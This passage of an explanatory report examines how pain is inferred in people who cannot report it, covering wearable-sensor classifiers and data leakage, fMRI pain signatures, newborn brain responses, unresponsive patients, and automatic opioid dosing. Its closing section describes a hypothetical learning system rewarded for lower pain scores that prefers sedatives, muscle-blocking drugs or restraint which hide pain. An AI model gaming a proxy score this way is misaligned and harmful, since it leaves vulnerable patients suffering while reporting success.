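F1 = 2 × positive predictive value × sensitivity / (positive predictive value + sensitivity)

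Their best model had an F1 of 0.815 for detecting pain and 0.552 for locating it. The detection score is only slightly above the 0.80 that a program would get by labelling every window as painful, since two thirds of the windows contained pain. The location score is close to what guessing between two places would score.

The detailed results imply a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 78%, so the model did better than chance. In these data, 87% of its alarms were correct, but that share would fall to 28% if only one window in ten contained pain.

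### Cold tests at the dentist

Studies of dental patients come closer to ordinary care than studies of laboratory volunteers. *A Multimodal Autonomic Sensing Framework for Objective Assessment of Patient Responses* (Kong, Choi and colleagues, September 2026) reported on 49 patients who needed root canal treatment. A dentist touched their teeth with a very cold cotton pellet while sensors recorded skin conductance, heartbeat intervals and the activity of nerves in the skin. Patients rated each sensation from 0 to 10. The dentist then classified the response as absent, mild or intense, and the model learned to predict the dentist's classifications.

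The model detected a response with a sensitivity of 75.2% and a specificity of 85.2% in patients it had not been trained on. A mild sensation of cold counted as a response, so these figures don't measure the detection of pain. The three-class results are a better measure of that.

| Dentist's judgement | Model: none | Model: mild | Model: intense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 14 | 10 |
| Mild | 24 | 36 | 25 |
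| Intense | 12 | 9 | 39 |

The model correctly classified 39 of the 60 intense responses (65%) and labelled 12 as no response. The dentist agreed on 39 (53%) of the 74 tests that the model labelled intense. These are modest results for a brief stimulus whose timing was known.

These results may also be slightly too favorable. Patients raised a hand when they felt the cold, and that movement, generally absent from the other tests, could itself have changed the heart rate or sweating. The study also excluded people taking drugs with anticholinergic side effects, which can suppress sweating, and many older people take such drugs.

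### Near-infrared sensing of the brain

Some classifiers use functional near-infrared spectroscopy, in which sensors on the head shine light through the skull to estimate blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. The AI4Pain volunteers wore a device with 24 channels over the front of the brain. Teams in the 2024 challenge could use these recordings and videos of the face, and the winner reached 49.3%, according to the AI4Pain Grand Challenge's *challenge results*.

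Later work has improved on this only a little. *A Lightweight Transformer for Pain Recognition from Brain Activity* (Gkikas, Arzate Cruz and colleagues, 2026) reports 50.00% on the test set using brain signals alone. The best earlier result it lists, 55.69%, came from a model that also used facial data. Becchetti and colleagues cite a simpler near-infrared classifier that reached 66.55% when tested on one volunteer at a time, so the processing and the choice of test subjects seem to make a large difference.

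Gkikas and colleagues also cite an earlier near-infrared study with an accuracy of 90.60%. The pain in that study may have been easier to classify, but scores above 90% are also common when a model is tested on people whose recordings were in its training data.

### How one person's windows inflate the score

Ana, Ben and Carla are hypothetical volunteers whose heart rates rise by six beats per minute when they are in pain. Researchers record each volunteer's heart rate during two periods without pain and two with pain.

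| Volunteer | Heart rate without pain | Heart rate in pain |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60, 61 | 66, 67 |
| Ben | 72, 73 | 78, 79 |
| Carla | 84, 85 | 90, 91 |

A simple model gives each new window the label of the training window with the closest heart rate. Suppose the researchers train it on the first number in each pair and test it on the second. Ana's 61 is closest to her own 60 and her 67 is closest to her own 66. The same happens with Ben and Carla, so the model gets all six test windows right.

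Now suppose they train the model on two people and test it on the third, leaving out each person in turn. Ana's heart rates are all closest to Ben's painless 72, so the model classifies all four as "no pain" and gets two right. Carla's are all closest to Ben's 79, so it classifies all four as "pain" and again gets two right. Ben's painless heart rates are closest to Ana's in pain, and his heart rates in pain are closest to Carla's without it, so the model gets all four wrong. It is right in 4 of 12 cases, which is worse than tossing a coin. The earlier score of 100% showed only that the model worked on people it had been trained on.

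This error is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test cases gets into the training. *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection* (Oliver and Dakshit, 2025) measured its effect with recordings of 15 people in neutral, stressful and amusing situations. Models of the same kind, each trained on a single sensor channel, had an average accuracy of 72.1% on new people and 99.9% when every person had windows in both the training and test data. With body temperature, accuracy rose from 55.0% to 99.9%. Temperature hardly changes from one second to the next, so a window just after the split can be almost identical to one just before it. Each person had only one recording session, so the gap reflects these slow changes as well as differences between people.

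Leakage is common in other fields too. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) cites a review by Kapoor and Narayanan that found it in at least 294 papers across 17 disciplines.

Keeping the test people out of the training data does not remove every bias. Gkikas, Kyprakis and Tsiknakis tried many ways of drawing skin conductance as a picture and compared them on the same 12 validation volunteers. One version reached 81.63% accuracy on those 12, but the team's accuracy on the secret test set was 55.17%. When many versions are compared on the same people, the best score is usually partly luck. Becchetti and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing their settings without data from the person they would test the model on.

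### New people, new pain and new places

Subtracting each person's resting heart rate would solve the problem with Ana, Ben and Carla, because their heart rates all rise by the same amount. Real people also differ in how strongly they react. In the BioVid tests by Hihn and colleagues, average accuracy on the easiest task was 85.75%, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points between volunteers. The model was nearly perfect for some people and probably of little use for others, and a nurse could not tell which group a nonspeaking patient belonged to.

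Classifiers trained on brief pain can also do poorly on longer pain. BioVid's heat stimuli lasted four seconds, but an arthritic hip can ache all day. Hihn and colleagues describe a study in which Ricken and colleagues trained a model on brief stimuli and tested it on longer ones. Using skin conductance, the model distinguished heat pain from no pain with 53.2% accuracy, barely better than guessing if the two were equally common. Accuracy rose to 59.6% when the researchers searched each long recording for the segment most like a brief stimulus.

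Timing is also a problem outside the laboratory. BioVid windows start at a fixed delay after the heat arrives, so a model can learn that sweating should increase at a certain point in the window. In a nursing home, nobody knows when a twinge began. The "no pain" category is also far broader there. The laboratory volunteers were resting, but Mrs Novak, the invented resident with the arthritic hip, may be eating, standing up, arguing with a carer or running a fever. A model trained without pain-free examples of these states has had little chance to learn to distinguish them from pain.

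### Pain, stress and exertion

Researchers can only find out whether a model separates pain from stress by testing it on people who are stressed but not in pain. The usual BioVid and AI4Pain scores do not include such a test. *ospEDA* (Lee, Kong and Chon, 2026) used recordings that would have allowed a small one. Ten volunteers had done a stressful task, naming the colour of printed words that spelled out other colours, and had touched a painful grill both with and without the task. But *ospEDA* compared levels of pain, so it left out the stage with the task alone.

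An earlier dental study by Kong's group recorded skin conductance in 51 patients during electric tests of their teeth. It distinguished pain that the patients rated at 4 or more from painless periods with a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 87%. This is encouraging because dental patients are often tense even when they feel no pain. But mild tension is much easier to distinguish from pain than the fear of someone who does not understand why a stranger is undressing her.

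Other studies leave out pain. *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025) tested models on wearable recordings of stress and exercise, and their average accuracy on new people was 71%. For recordings of mental effort, it was 50%. Such models may be useful for tracking stress, but these results don't show how they would label recordings from someone with a painful hip.

A classifier may score well on stress without detecting the body's stress response. In Oliver and Dakshit's tests on new people, accelerometers, which measure movement and posture, gave accuracies of 75 to 80%, compared with 75% for skin conductance and 83% for the heart signal. The participants had probably sat or moved differently in the stressful situation, and a model could pick up those differences instead of stress. A pain monitor could likewise detect movement instead of pain if most of its painful examples came from residents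 who were being moved.

### Wearable sensors and agitation in dementia

The pain classifiers described here were tested only on volunteers and dental patients who could say what they felt. The closest studies of people with dementia used sensors to detect agitation and checked the results against what others observed, for example on surveys or CCTV, so they do not show whether the sensors can detect pain.

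*Multimodal Detection of Agitation in People With Dementia in Clinical Settings* describes a pilot study of ten patients with severe dementia in Ontario, who wore a wristband while cameras filmed them. A model trained on the whole group detected agitation with 98% accuracy, and the researchers found warning patterns about six minutes before an episode, which could give a carer time to turn off a loud television or take someone to the toilet. But ten patients are too few to show that the model would work for others, and the 98% would be inflated if segments of the same patients' recordings appeared in both the training and test data.

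The most useful signals in the Ontario study were pulse rate and activity. Agitated people move more, so a wristband can detect agitation largely by detecting movement. This is a reasonable way to detect pacing at night, but it would miss a resident who lies still because moving hurts.

A highly accurate classifier can also raise many false alarms, because agitation is rare compared with calm. *Digital biomarkers for early agitation detection in dementia* reviews a study by Hekmati-Athar and colleagues that used noise, light, temperature and other conditions in the home to predict agitation. Accuracy was 98.6% and sensitivity 84.8%. These figures imply that about 87% of the alarms were correct if agitation was present 5% of the time, but only about 40% if it was present 1% of the time.

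Larger studies support more cautious conclusions. *Physiological Profiling of Agitation in Dementia*, with 30 people, found that wearable signals contained information about agitation but that models needed to be specific to a group or a patient. Agitation became more common as the day went on, so a model could gain some accuracy from the time of day alone. *An interpretable machine learning tool for in-home monitoring of agitation episodes* describes a tool that sorts its estimates into traffic-light colours to limit false alarms, so that carers can concentrate on the cases with the highest model confidence.

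### What better models can fix

Better models have slowly improved the scores. On BioVid's easiest task, accuracy on new people rose from 77.8% in 2014 to 83.1% in 2015 and 87.5% in 2025, according to figures that Kong and colleagues collected. More elaborate models do not always help. In the study of arm and hand pain, a collection of simple decision trees had an F1 of 0.54 across the three classes, compared with 0.47 for the best neural network, probably because the training data came from only 41 people.

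Better models can filter out noise, combine sensors and adjust to individual people. Hihn and colleagues gave their model a few labelled segments of recordings from each new volunteer, and accuracy on BioVid's five levels rose from 35.5% to 40.1%. Nearly everyone's results improved when the model had ten examples of each level. But the gains were in the intermediate levels, and the model became worse at recognising "no pain", which could mean more false alarms in a nursing home. The method also needs labelled examples from each person, which Mrs Novak can no longer supply.

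A better model trained on the same labels would only predict the temperature of the heating device or the dentist's opinion more accurately. To predict felt pain, it would need people's own ratings of every stimulus. Kong and colleagues collected such ratings for each cold test, so researchers could train a model on them. To distinguish pain from fear, the model would also need recordings of frightened people who say that nothing hurts. Researchers can collect both kinds of data from people who can report what they feel. For residents like Mrs Novak, the labels would still have to come from observers, and the model would learn the observers' mistakes.

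## What brain activity adds

A stiff face can hide pain from an observer, and a beta-blocker can hide it from a heart monitor, but feeling pain still depends on the brain. Blood oxygen in the brain changes when nerve cells become active, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks these changes in thousands of small cubes called voxels. During painful heat, the signal rises in a set of regions that researchers used to call the "pain matrix", which includes the thalamus, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. Many of these regions also respond to sounds, flashes and ordinary touch, so researchers now look for patterns of activity across them.

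### A weighted sum over voxels

The best-known pattern is the neurologic pain signature. Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, derived it from 20 healthy volunteers with an average age of 29. Each volunteer received heat on the forearm at four intensities, 12 times each, and rated it. The researchers averaged each person's scans at each intensity, which gave 80 brain maps with matching ratings. A regression program then compressed the voxels into a smaller number of components, dropped those that didn't help to predict the ratings, and worked out a weight for every voxel. To score a new scan, the software multiplies the activity in each voxel (x) by its weight (w) and adds up the results:

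signature response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The next table shows this calculation for an invented brain with three voxels. The photograph activates the first two, but the negative weight on the visual area keeps the total low.

| Voxel | Weight | Painful heat | Warmth | Upsetting photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insula | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Thalamus | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Visual area | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
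| Signature response | | 1.55 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

This signature was trained to predict how much pain people reported, whereas the BioVid classifiers were trained to predict the temperature of a heating device. Training on reports seems to have helped a little. In a second group of volunteers, the signature's response had a correlation of 0.73 with reported pain and 0.65 with temperature.

### Accuracy in healthy volunteers

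Wager and colleagues tested the signature in two ways. One compared a single response with a threshold. The other, a forced choice, compared two brain maps from the same person and classified the one with the higher response as more painful.

| Comparison | People | Sensitivity | Specificity | Forced choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painful heat or warmth, original group | 20 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
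| Painful heat or warmth, second scanner | 33 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Painful heat or warmth, third group | 40 | 85% | 78% | 93% |
| Painful heat or photograph of an ex-partner | 40 | 85% | 73% | 95% |
| Painful heat or warmth, before an opioid | 21 | 90% | 81% | 90% |
| Painful heat or warmth, during the opioid | 21 | 86% | 62% | 76% |

The first two rows overstate accuracy because the researchers chose the threshold that made the fewest errors in the same data. In the third group they kept the threshold from the original group, and specificity fell to 78%. At that specificity, if one scan in ten came from someone in pain, only about 30% of the alarms would be correct.

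The forced choice does better because it cancels out lasting differences between people and scanners. However, to tell whether Mrs Novak, the invented resident with the arthritic hip, was in pain, a doctor would need a second scan taken when she was known to be free of pain. Each figure also comes from averaging over several stimuli at known times. *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception* reports that the signature and a second one trained on what the first had missed together explain 25.7% of the variation in ratings of single stimuli, and 89.4% when 25 stimuli with similar ratings are averaged. Doctors couldn't do the same averaging for an aching hip, because they can't switch the pain on and off.

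### Breathlessness, finger tapping and placebos

The photographs of ex-partners were a fairly easy test of specificity, because looking at a picture involves little bodily sensation. Harrison, Hayen and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test in *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature*, making it difficult for 59 healthy volunteers across two studies to breathe in through a mouthpiece. The signature responded to the breathlessness and to waiting for it. It also responded to finger tapping in the study that included it, although none of these tasks was meant to hurt.

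The researchers included no painful condition for comparison, so these responses may have been much smaller than responses to pain. Still, any response to breathlessness is a problem in intensive care, where patients on ventilators may be short of breath. The part of the pattern in the back of the insula did not respond to any of the tasks and might be more specific.

A signature can also miss changes in what people report. Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager (2018) pooled data from 603 people in placebo experiments. The signature was positive during painful stimulation in 95.4% of them. Placebo treatment lowered reported pain by about 0.66 standard deviations but lowered the signature by less than 0.1. Zunhammer and colleagues conclude that placebos act mostly through brain mechanisms other than those that process nociception. If so, the signature leaves out part of what makes pain better or worse.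 Mrs Novak's score might stay the same even if she suffers less when a carer holds her hand.

Other signatures are designed to detect unpleasantness in general. *A shared threat-anticipation circuit is dynamically engaged at different moments* describes one, developed by Čeko, Wager and colleagues, that responds to painful heat and pressure and to unpleasant photographs and sounds, but not to the intensity of pleasant feelings. The study used it to track people's distress while they waited for a threat, without interrupting them to ask. Such a signature doesn't require fear and anger to have separate patterns, and it fits with treating a high pain score as a sign of distress. It can't show whether the cause is a painful hip or an unfamiliar person.

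### Effect size and retest reliability

The fMRI-based neurologic pain signature tracks changes in one person's pain better than differences in pain between people. Han, Ashar and colleagues (2022), in *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature*, analyzed data from 295 people in eight studies. The effect size was very large for predicting changes in a person's own ratings (d = 1.45) but moderate for differences between people (d = 0.49). By the usual conversion, 0.49 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. With normally distributed scores, the signature would then put two people in the same order as their own ratings about 58% of the time. Han and colleagues conclude that the signature cannot replace pain reports for measuring differences between individuals.

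Retest reliability was 0.84 within a day, 0.74 over five days and 0.46 over a month. The decline looks like an effect of time, but the studies also used fewer and fewer stimuli per person: 69.5 on average, then 30, then 5. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the number of stimuli:

reliability of k stimuli = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

A reliability of 0.84 with 69.5 stimuli implies a reliability of about 0.07 for one stimulus, which gives 0.69 for 30 stimuli and 0.27 for five. Both are below what the researchers observed, so the smaller number of stimuli could explain the whole decline. The calculation is rough because researchers in the one-month study pressed the thumbnails of people with back pain instead of heating the skin of healthy volunteers. Han and colleagues estimated that excellent reliability requires 60 or more stimuli per person, which is a lot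 to inflict on someone who can't consent or ask for a break.

### Signatures since 2022

Some later work studied patients instead of healthy volunteers. *The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo* (López-Solà, Pujol and colleagues, 2022) reports an effect in people with arthritic knees, a condition much closer to Mrs Novak's than a hot plate on the forearm is.

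In *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict differences in pain sensitivity between people, which the older signature captures poorly. They used data from 1,046 people in China, the United States and South Korea. People's average ratings of the same laser pulse ranged from 0.8 to 9.9 out of 10. The model explained about 24% of this variation in 200 people held back for testing. It did less well on pressure pain in another group, where its standardised coefficients were 0.20 to 0.28.

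The older signature failed to predict pain sensitivity in some of these groups, including one with an average age over 60 in which some people had lasting nerve pain after shingles. Zhang's model predicted sensitivity in that group, with a correlation of 0.56 in the patients, but the whole group had only 36 people. Adding questionnaires and sensory tests to the brain data raised the share of variation explained to 36%, but this can't be done for people who can't answer a questionnaire. The model needed training data from at least 150 people to perform steadily, and with 70 or fewer it did worse than guessing the average rating for everyone.

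All of these signatures require a stimulus. *Biological markers and psychosocial factors predict chronic pain conditions* (2025) instead used resting brain scans to recognise fibromyalgia, chronic fatigue syndrome and widespread pain, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.66. These are too low to identify who has one of these conditions, let alone who is in pain at a given moment.

### People born unable to feel pain

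A few people never feel pain because both copies of their gene for Nav1.7, a sodium channel in the nerves, are defective. In these people, unlike almost anyone else, researchers can apply a normally painful stimulus and know that it doesn't hurt. For *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals* (2016), Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues pressed a fine tip against the hands of two such people and four healthy controls while scanning their brains. Both groups rated the sensation about equally strong (4.6 and 4.4 out of 10). The controls rated the pain at 3.2 on average, while the two pain-free participants felt none. Yet both pain-free participants had normal activation in the brain regions that usually respond to painful stimuli.

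With two people in one group and four in the other, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the groups respond alike. Even without that comparison, the activation in the two pain-free people shows that these regions can respond to a jab that doesn't hurt, presumably because the jab is noticeable.

If a brain region responded to 95% of painful jabs and 90% of startling but painless ones, its activation would raise the odds of pain by only about 6%. *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks*, a June 2026 review, also criticises the lack of specificity in brain regions that respond to pain, and reports that their responses depend on novelty, expectation and attention.

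Salomons and colleagues looked at whole regions and did not apply the weighted signature. *Defining the Functional Role of NaV1.7 in Human Nociception* (McDermott, Weir and colleagues, 2019) applied it to one man with the same condition. The study also replaced the jab, whose touch people with the condition can feel normally, with heat on skin treated with capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn. Twelve controls rated this at about 50 out of 100, and the man rated it 0. The controls showed the signature and he did not, although blood flow still rose in his anterior cingulate cortex.

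This result supports the weighted pattern, but it comes from one person. Even if he scored below all 12 controls, he would rank last by chance one time in 13. The reported p-value, below 0.001, presumably comes from treating his six repeated trials as if they came from six people. The experiment also can't show whether the signature tracks nociception or felt pain, because he had neither. The researchers recorded from 38 slow nerve fibres in him and two others with the condition, and found none that behaved like a pain fibre.

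A brain signature could also miss pain that is present. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes someone who had lost much of the insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala on both sides of the brain. The patient still reported pain, grimaced, cried out and pulled away, sometimes excessively. A signature that relies heavily on the insula and cingulate could easily give such a person a low score. Wager and colleagues accept that their method could not rule out pain that arises in the brain in an unusual way, and brain damage is common among the people doctors would most want to test.

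### The IASP task force on brain-based tests

In 2015, a US trial court admitted fMRI evidence of a person's pain. That year, the International Association for the Study of Pain set up a task force on brain-based tests for chronic pain. The task force concluded in 2017 that brain imaging was not reliable enough to support or contradict anyone's claim to be in pain, and that it should supplement self-report rather than replace it.

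The task force also said that for a test to be usable, its developers must specify the exact voxels and weights and show that it works in individuals whose pain the analyst doesn't know. They must also measure its sensitivity and specificity in the same kind of patient, and with the same scanner and procedure, as in actual use. In 2017 no test met these criteria.

Two of the association's technical warnings matter especially for old people with lasting pain. Ordinary fMRI detects changes, so it can barely detect an ache that stays constant throughout the scan. Blood vessel disease can also alter the signal without any change in nerve activity. The association does not appear to have revised its position, and the newer signatures give little reason to do so. Near-infrared sensing, the portable alternative, has so far been even less accurate.

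### The brain's response to a heel lance

Newborns can't lie still in a scanner on request, but researchers have scanned some while they slept. *How do babies feel pain?* (Ranger and Grunau, 2015) discusses an fMRI study by Goksan and colleagues that suggests healthy full-term newborns experience some aspects of pain much as adults do. The study by Salomons and colleagues weakens that inference, because the same brain regions can be active without the same feeling.

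Electrodes on the scalp are more practical. They pick up a characteristic wave at the top of the head about half a second after a nurse pricks a newborn's heel for a blood test. In 2017, Hartley and colleagues made a template from the average shape of this wave. They score a new recording by finding the size at which the template fits it best. The score rises with the strength of the stimulus and falls when doctors numb the skin first. This shows that the wave depends on signals from the skin (nociception), but nobody can check it against what the baby feels.

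Researchers have used such waves as an outcome in drug trials, and the results have sometimes conflicted with observational scales. Hospitals often give newborns sugar solution before a heel lance because it lowers their scores on these scales. In a 2010 trial, Slater and colleagues gave newborns sugar solution or water and analysed 44 of them. The average score on a scale that combines facial expression with heart rate and blood oxygen was 5.8 with sugar and 8.5 with water. Seven of the 20 babies given sugar did not change their facial expression, while all 24 given water did. The brain response, however, was about the same in both groups.

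Sugar may calm the face without reducing the pain, in which case hospitals have been wrong to rely on the scales. But in adults, placebos lower reported pain with almost no effect on the neurologic pain signature, so sugar could also make the lance less unpleasant without changing the first wave of brain activity the lance causes. The trial can't show which explanation is right, but it does show that a hospital could call the same treatment effective or useless depending on the outcome it chose.

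Stress can also weaken the link between brain activity and pain behaviour. Jones and colleagues reported in 2017 that newborns who were more stressed before a heel lance had larger brain responses but did not show correspondingly more pain behaviour. A stressed baby may therefore look calmer than its brain activity would suggest.

In 2018, Hartley and colleagues used the wave as one of two main outcomes in a trial of morphine for premature babies having a heel lance and an eye examination. Morphine had no clear benefit on either the wave or the observational scale. The researchers stopped the trial early because some babies had trouble breathing. With about 15 babies in each group, the trial could have missed a useful effect.

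### A pain scale for unresponsive patients

After a severe brain injury, some people open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. Doctors call this unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, formerly the vegetative state. Others are minimally conscious and show brief or inconsistent signs of awareness. Clinicians can assess both groups with the Nociception Coma Scale-Revised, in which they press on a fingernail and score three kinds of response for a total of 0 to 9.

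| Points | Movement | Voice | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | None |
| 1 | Abnormal posture | Groan | Startle or reflex mouth movement |
| 2 | Pulls the limb away | Other vocal sound | Grimace |
| 3 | Reaches for the painful spot | Understandable words | Crying |

In 2012 the scale's developers, Chatelle and colleagues, proposed a cut-off of 4, with a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 97%. The specificity is far better than that of the dementia scales, but the task was easier because the scale only had to separate a painful stimulus from a harmless one, at a time the examiner chose. The figures don't measure how well it detects what the patient feels. Reaching for the painful spot, which earns a top score, also takes more motor control than stiffening, so a patient who recovers some movement could score higher without hurting more.

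Brain scans don't easily show whether someone is suffering. *Brain processing of pain in patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome* divides the regions that respond to pain into a sensory network and one for emotion and thought. The second network includes the anterior cingulate cortex and the front of the insula. These regions can be active without pain, and losing them does not eliminate pain, so activity in this network is not clear evidence of suffering.

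### Patients who follow commands only in their brain activity

Some of these patients understand what people say to them. To identify them, researchers ask each patient to alternate several times between imagining an action, such as playing tennis, for up to 30 seconds and resting. If brain activity rises and falls with the instructions, the patient must have heard, understood and followed them. A reflex is much less likely to explain this result than a response to a pinch.

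Bodien and colleagues (2024) used fMRI, scalp electrodes or both to look for responses to commands in the brain activity of 353 people with disorders of consciousness. They found such responses in 60 (25%) of the 241 people who did not respond to commands at the bedside. But the test also missed most of those who did respond at the bedside, detecting only 43 of 112 (38%). A negative result is therefore poor evidence that a patient is unaware, and the true share of unresponsive patients who can follow commands could be well above a quarter.

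Some patients who cannot speak but can follow instructions can answer yes-or-no questions through a brain scan. In 2010, Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues asked a man to imagine playing tennis for "yes" and walking through his home for "no", two tasks that activate different parts of the brain. They asked him six questions about his family and past. They could read an answer from five of the scans, and all five answers were right. Guessing would get all five right once in 32 times. Only five of the 54 patients in the study, including this man, could control their brain activity on request.

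Two years later, Adrian Owen's team in Canada used the same method to ask Scott Routley whether he was in pain, and his brain activity indicated "no". Doctors had thought him vegetative for more than a decade after a car accident.

Answering a question by imagining tennis in a scanner is a form of self-report. Researchers need to recognize only the brain activity of imagining tennis, not that of pain, and they can check that they recognize it by asking questions whose answers they already know. They can also repeat a question to reduce errors. If each scan gives the right answer 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three scans will be right about 97% of the time.

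Asking questions during a brain scan can't help most people who cannot speak. Newborns don't understand the questions, and someone with advanced dementia would probably lose track of the instructions before the scan was over. Few people with brain injuries have managed to answer either. A doctor can ask those few whether they are in pain, where it hurts, and whether the last dose of pain medication helped.

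## What follows for AI systems that act on inferred welfare

Mrs Novak, the invented resident, can't tell a doctor that the last dose did nothing, as a patient who can answer questions through a brain scan could. A mistake about her pain may therefore last until someone else notices it. The harm depends partly on how much the software can do on its own.

### Displaying, recommending and acting

Some systems, such as PainChek, only display a score. The FDA requires PainChek's label to tell users to interpret the result in the context of all available clinical information. Other systems link the score to a treatment, as in the trial where anaesthetists gave an opioid whenever a patient's pupil score was above 3. A third kind changes the treatment automatically.

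The systems that detect agitation in people with dementia, such as the Ontario wristband and the in-home tool with traffic-light colours, alert carers, who decide how to respond. Systems that act on their own are most developed in the operating theatre, where an anaesthetist is always present.

### A trial of automatic pain relief

A closed-loop system measures the patient, adjusts the treatment and measures again. Earlier systems often controlled both the anaesthetic and the opioid using a single measure of brain activity, which is neither sensitive nor specific to nociception. In *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, Hureau, Caillau and colleagues (2025) tested a system that uses the Analgesia Nociception Index (ANI), the heart-rhythm score that falls when nociception rises. The University Hospital of Lille built the software and connected it to a pump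 containing the opioid remifentanil. These are the system's main rules, with doses in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

| Reading | Response |
|---|---|
| Average ANI below 50 and falling | Raise the dose by 0.01 |
| Latest ANI below 50 and falling steeply | Give a ten-second burst |
| Average ANI above 75 and rising | Lower the dose by 0.01 |
| Systolic blood pressure below 100 and falling | Cut the dose in proportion to the fall |
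| Systolic blood pressure below 80, or heart rate below 45 | Stop the drug |

The rules on blood pressure and heart rate override the others. When pressure is falling between 100 and 80, the software calculates:

new dose = old dose × [1 − (previous pressure − current pressure) / (previous pressure − 80)]

If the pressure drops from 100 to 90, a dose of 0.30 becomes 0.30 × (1 − 10/20) = 0.15. The software waits at least ten seconds between changes.

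The trial randomised 52 adults having burned skin removed and replaced with grafts. The software adjusted the remifentanil in one group, and anaesthetists adjusted it by hand in the other, following a written protocol based on the same index. The median dose was 17.8% lower with the software (0.125 versus 0.152). The two groups started anaesthesia on different dosing schedules, which could explain some of the difference.

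The software changed the dose a median of 57 times per operation, compared with 7 times by hand, but it was no better at controlling the index. The average ANI was between 50 and 70 for 46% of the time in both groups. According to the abstract, patients spent 4.2% of the operation with unstable heart rate or blood pressure under the software and 19.4% under manual control. Those figures appear to cover only the patients who had such an episode, 12 in the software group and 8 in the manual group, a difference that could be chance. The software seems to have shortened these episodes without preventing them.

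For 9 of the 26 patients in the software group, anaesthetists had to interrupt the automatic mode to give extra remifentanil. The patients rated their pain for two hours after waking, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. This is encouraging evidence that the software is safe under close supervision, but it doesn't show that patients hurt less.

Hureau and colleagues knew of no other nociception monitor used to control an opioid automatically. They expect the results to hold for other operations but want further trials. An engineer stood by in case the software failed, and the trial excluded people who couldn't consent and people with pacemakers or abnormal heart rhythms. A nursing home has many residents in these excluded groups and nobody at the bedside to interrupt the pump.

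### When suffering is likely enough to act

Suppose a carer is deciding whether to give Mrs Novak a drug. If she is in pain, the drug brings a benefit, after subtracting its side effects. If she isn't, it does only harm. Writing p for the probability that she is in pain:

expected gain from acting = p × net benefit of needed action − (1 − p) × harm of needless action

The gain is positive when p is above this threshold:

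threshold = harm of needless action / (harm of needless action + net benefit of needed action)

The values below are invented. A needless dose of paracetamol does 1 unit of harm and a needed one brings 19 units of benefit, so a dose is worth giving when the probability that it is needed exceeds 1 / (1 + 19) = 5%. A needless dose of an opioid can cause constipation, drowsiness or a fall, so it counts as 20 units of harm. A needed dose brings 20 units of benefit, so the threshold is 20 / (20 + 20) = 50%.

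The next table applies these thresholds to the earlier example of a pain scale with a sensitivity and a specificity of 60%.

| Share of residents in pain | Score | Chance that this resident is in pain | Paracetamol (above 5%) | Opioid (above 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Low | 11% | Give | Withhold |
| 15% | High | 21% | Give | Withhold |
| 50% | Low | 40% | Give | Withhold |
| 50% | High | 60% | Give | Give |

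The two drugs need different alarm levels. If a home gave either drug only when the chance of pain was above 50%, residents with a 40% chance would go without paracetamol, and each would be worse off by an average of 0.4 × 19 − 0.6 × 1 = 7 units. If it gave either drug whenever the chance was above 5%, residents with a 21% chance would get an opioid, and each would be worse off by an average of 0.79 × 20 − 0.21 × 20 = 11.6 units.

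The score also changes only one decision in the table, the one about opioids in the home where half the residents are in pain. A score is useful only if high and low results lead to different decisions. In the home where 15% are in pain, a high score would have to multiply the odds of pain by about 5.7 to justify an opioid on these values, but a high score on this scale multiplies them by 1.5.

A drug with few side effects can still have a high threshold if it rarely helps. In the placebo-controlled trial of paracetamol in people with dementia, pain scores did not improve on the drug. If paracetamol rarely helped Mrs Novak, so that a dose given when she was in pain brought only 1 unit of benefit on average, its threshold would rise from 5% to 50%. The threshold also depends on how severe the pain is. If an opioid would relieve agony worth 80 units, its threshold would fall to 20%. To decide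 whether to treat, a system therefore needs to estimate the treatment's likely benefits and harms as well as whether someone is in pain.

The formula also compares giving a drug only with doing nothing. A carer can usually go and check on the resident, which takes a few minutes and may disturb the resident's sleep. Checking can be worthwhile even when the probability of pain is very low, and it may reveal a different problem, such as a shirt that is too small.

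### What happens when a system is rewarded for a lower score

A fixed rule can only do what its designers wrote into it. A system that learns by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning, repeats whatever earned it a reward. If the reward is a falling pain score, the system will favour any action that lowers the score, including one that only hides the pain. In a simple model:

score = suffering × share of the suffering that shows

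Mrs Novak scored 8 on PAINAD when she stood up. The table counts all 8 points as pain and uses invented numbers for each action's effect.

| Action | Suffering | Share that shows | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| Give a painkiller that suits her hip | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| Give a sedative | 7 | 40% | 2.8 |
| Leave her in her chair | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Give a muscle-blocking drug | 9 | 0% | 0 |

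The painkiller best relieves Mrs Novak's pain when she stands, but every other action except doing nothing gives a lower score than it does. No nursing home would give a muscle-blocking drug, though intensive care units do. Restraint works similarly, since holding her arms would stop her from pushing the carer away, which could lower her score while making her more afraid.

Leaving her in the chair is harder to judge, because it really would reduce her pain today, but she would also lose the ability to walk. Her score doesn't reflect that loss, so a system rewarded only for the score would get no reward for helping her stand.

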